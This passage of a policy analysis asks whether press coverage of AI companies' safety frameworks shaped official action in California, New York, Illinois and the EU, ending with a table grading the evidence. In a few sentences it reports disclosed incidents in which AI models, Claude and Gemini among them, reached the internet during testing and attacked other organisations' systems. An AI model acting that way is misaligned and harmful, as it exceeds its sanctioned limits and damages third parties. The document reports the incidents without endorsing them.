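Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In New York, it can have influenced only the later stages of the RAISE Act, because both houses of the legislature had already passed that bill when the California committee analysed SB 53 in September 2025. California's staff were already comparing the two bills, so the states were evidently learning from one another before either law was final.

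In the version California's staff examined, the RAISE Act required developers to have a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Neither requirement depends on how a particular company worded a clause in its framework.

Illinois also restored an audit requirement that California had dropped. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 also includes auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire them by the end of December.

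Audits could eventually make officials more interested in the wording of frameworks, because an auditor checking whether a company has followed its framework must decide what each clause requires. No known article about a clause prompted the audits. The accord came soon after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Those incidents may well have mattered more than any article, but the timing alone isn't proof.

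Fairly judging the press's role in these three measures would require searching bill files, hearing records and drafts. Finding the same idea in an earlier newsletter would not be enough, since legislators in one state could have copied the idea from another state.

### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The first known test of those powers came from incidents that AI companies disclosed. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September that Google had disclosed a similar incident involving Gemini.

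Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relayed the Euronews report, the AI Office had sent the companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

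The inquiry therefore began with incidents and continued because the documents were inadequate. Virkkunen's three subjects all appear in company frameworks, but she did not mention a threshold or a clause. In its requests, the Commission may have asked about specific wording, but her public description is too general to show whether it did.

The grade for news coverage of the incidents is "echoed". Reporters began writing about the breaches in July, and the AI Office acted by October. But the companies had announced the breaches themselves, so officials could have learned of them from those announcements instead of the news.

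*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The AI Act exempts research activities, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

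If the Commission pursues that argument, it will have to examine what companies promise about unreleased models. Officials would then need details such as OpenAI's safeguard for "large-scale internal deployment", and they would have found that wording because of an incident.

The EU's code of practice, which spells out the AI Act's requirements for these companies, came from a different process. Williams and Freund, who count company frameworks among the law's foundations, note that the information in Anthropic's new Risk Reports broadly matches what the code calls for in its "Safety and Security Reports". That suggests regulators and companies are converging on similar documents, but it is weak evidence of who borrowed from whom and no evidence of whether a journalist helped.

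### Coverage that follows officials

All this suggests that officials may first hear about framework details from companies and experts rather than from journalists, and that reporters may then cover what officials are already doing. Older research found this pattern elsewhere. Walgrave and Van Aelst cite a 1977 study in which The New York Times followed the US Senate's work on three safety laws rather than leading it. They also quote the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed Washington insiders and concluded that the media mostly "report what is going on in government".

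OpenAI outlined its first Preparedness Framework to a Senate forum before publishing it. Wiener took his ideas from a report the governor had commissioned. Euronews reported the Commission's requests after the AI Office had sent them.

SB 53 may widen the gap between what officials and journalists know. It exempts companies' summaries of internal risks and their incident reports from California's public records law, so officials will sometimes know more about a model than any journalist can. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish information about incidents, but only in anonymised, combined form. The secrecy will also make it harder to trace what influenced officials, because a decision based on a confidential report could look like a response to a news story from the same week.

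The objection is convincing for legislation but weaker for information that a company would rather not volunteer, such as whether a government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the halt clause that OpenAI left out of its posts about Astra. Officials who rely on companies for such details will miss some of them. Independent researchers can supply missing details, but they cannot make a company answer questions. Reporters cannot either, but they can publish the fact that a company did not answer.

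The table grades the evidence that coverage of a framework, safety report or incident influenced each official action. "Not graded" means that a fair grade would require searching the drafting records.

| Official action | What it responded to | Best-documented source | Grade for press coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| British parliamentarians' letter, August 2025 | Missing document | Fortune, through PauseAI | Cited |
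| California committee's analysis of SB 53, September 2025 | Companies' voluntary commitments | Expert group; trade associations | No trace for framework coverage |
| California attorney general's statement, February 2026 | Disputed wording | A question from Fortune | Reply to a reporter only |
| European Commission's requests, by October 2026 | Incidents, then insufficient documents | Companies' own disclosures | Echoed, for the incidents |
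| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Mainly missing documents and incidents | Other states' bills | Not graded |
| EU code of practice | Existing company practice | Company frameworks | Not graded |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Possibly incidents | Not established | Not graded |
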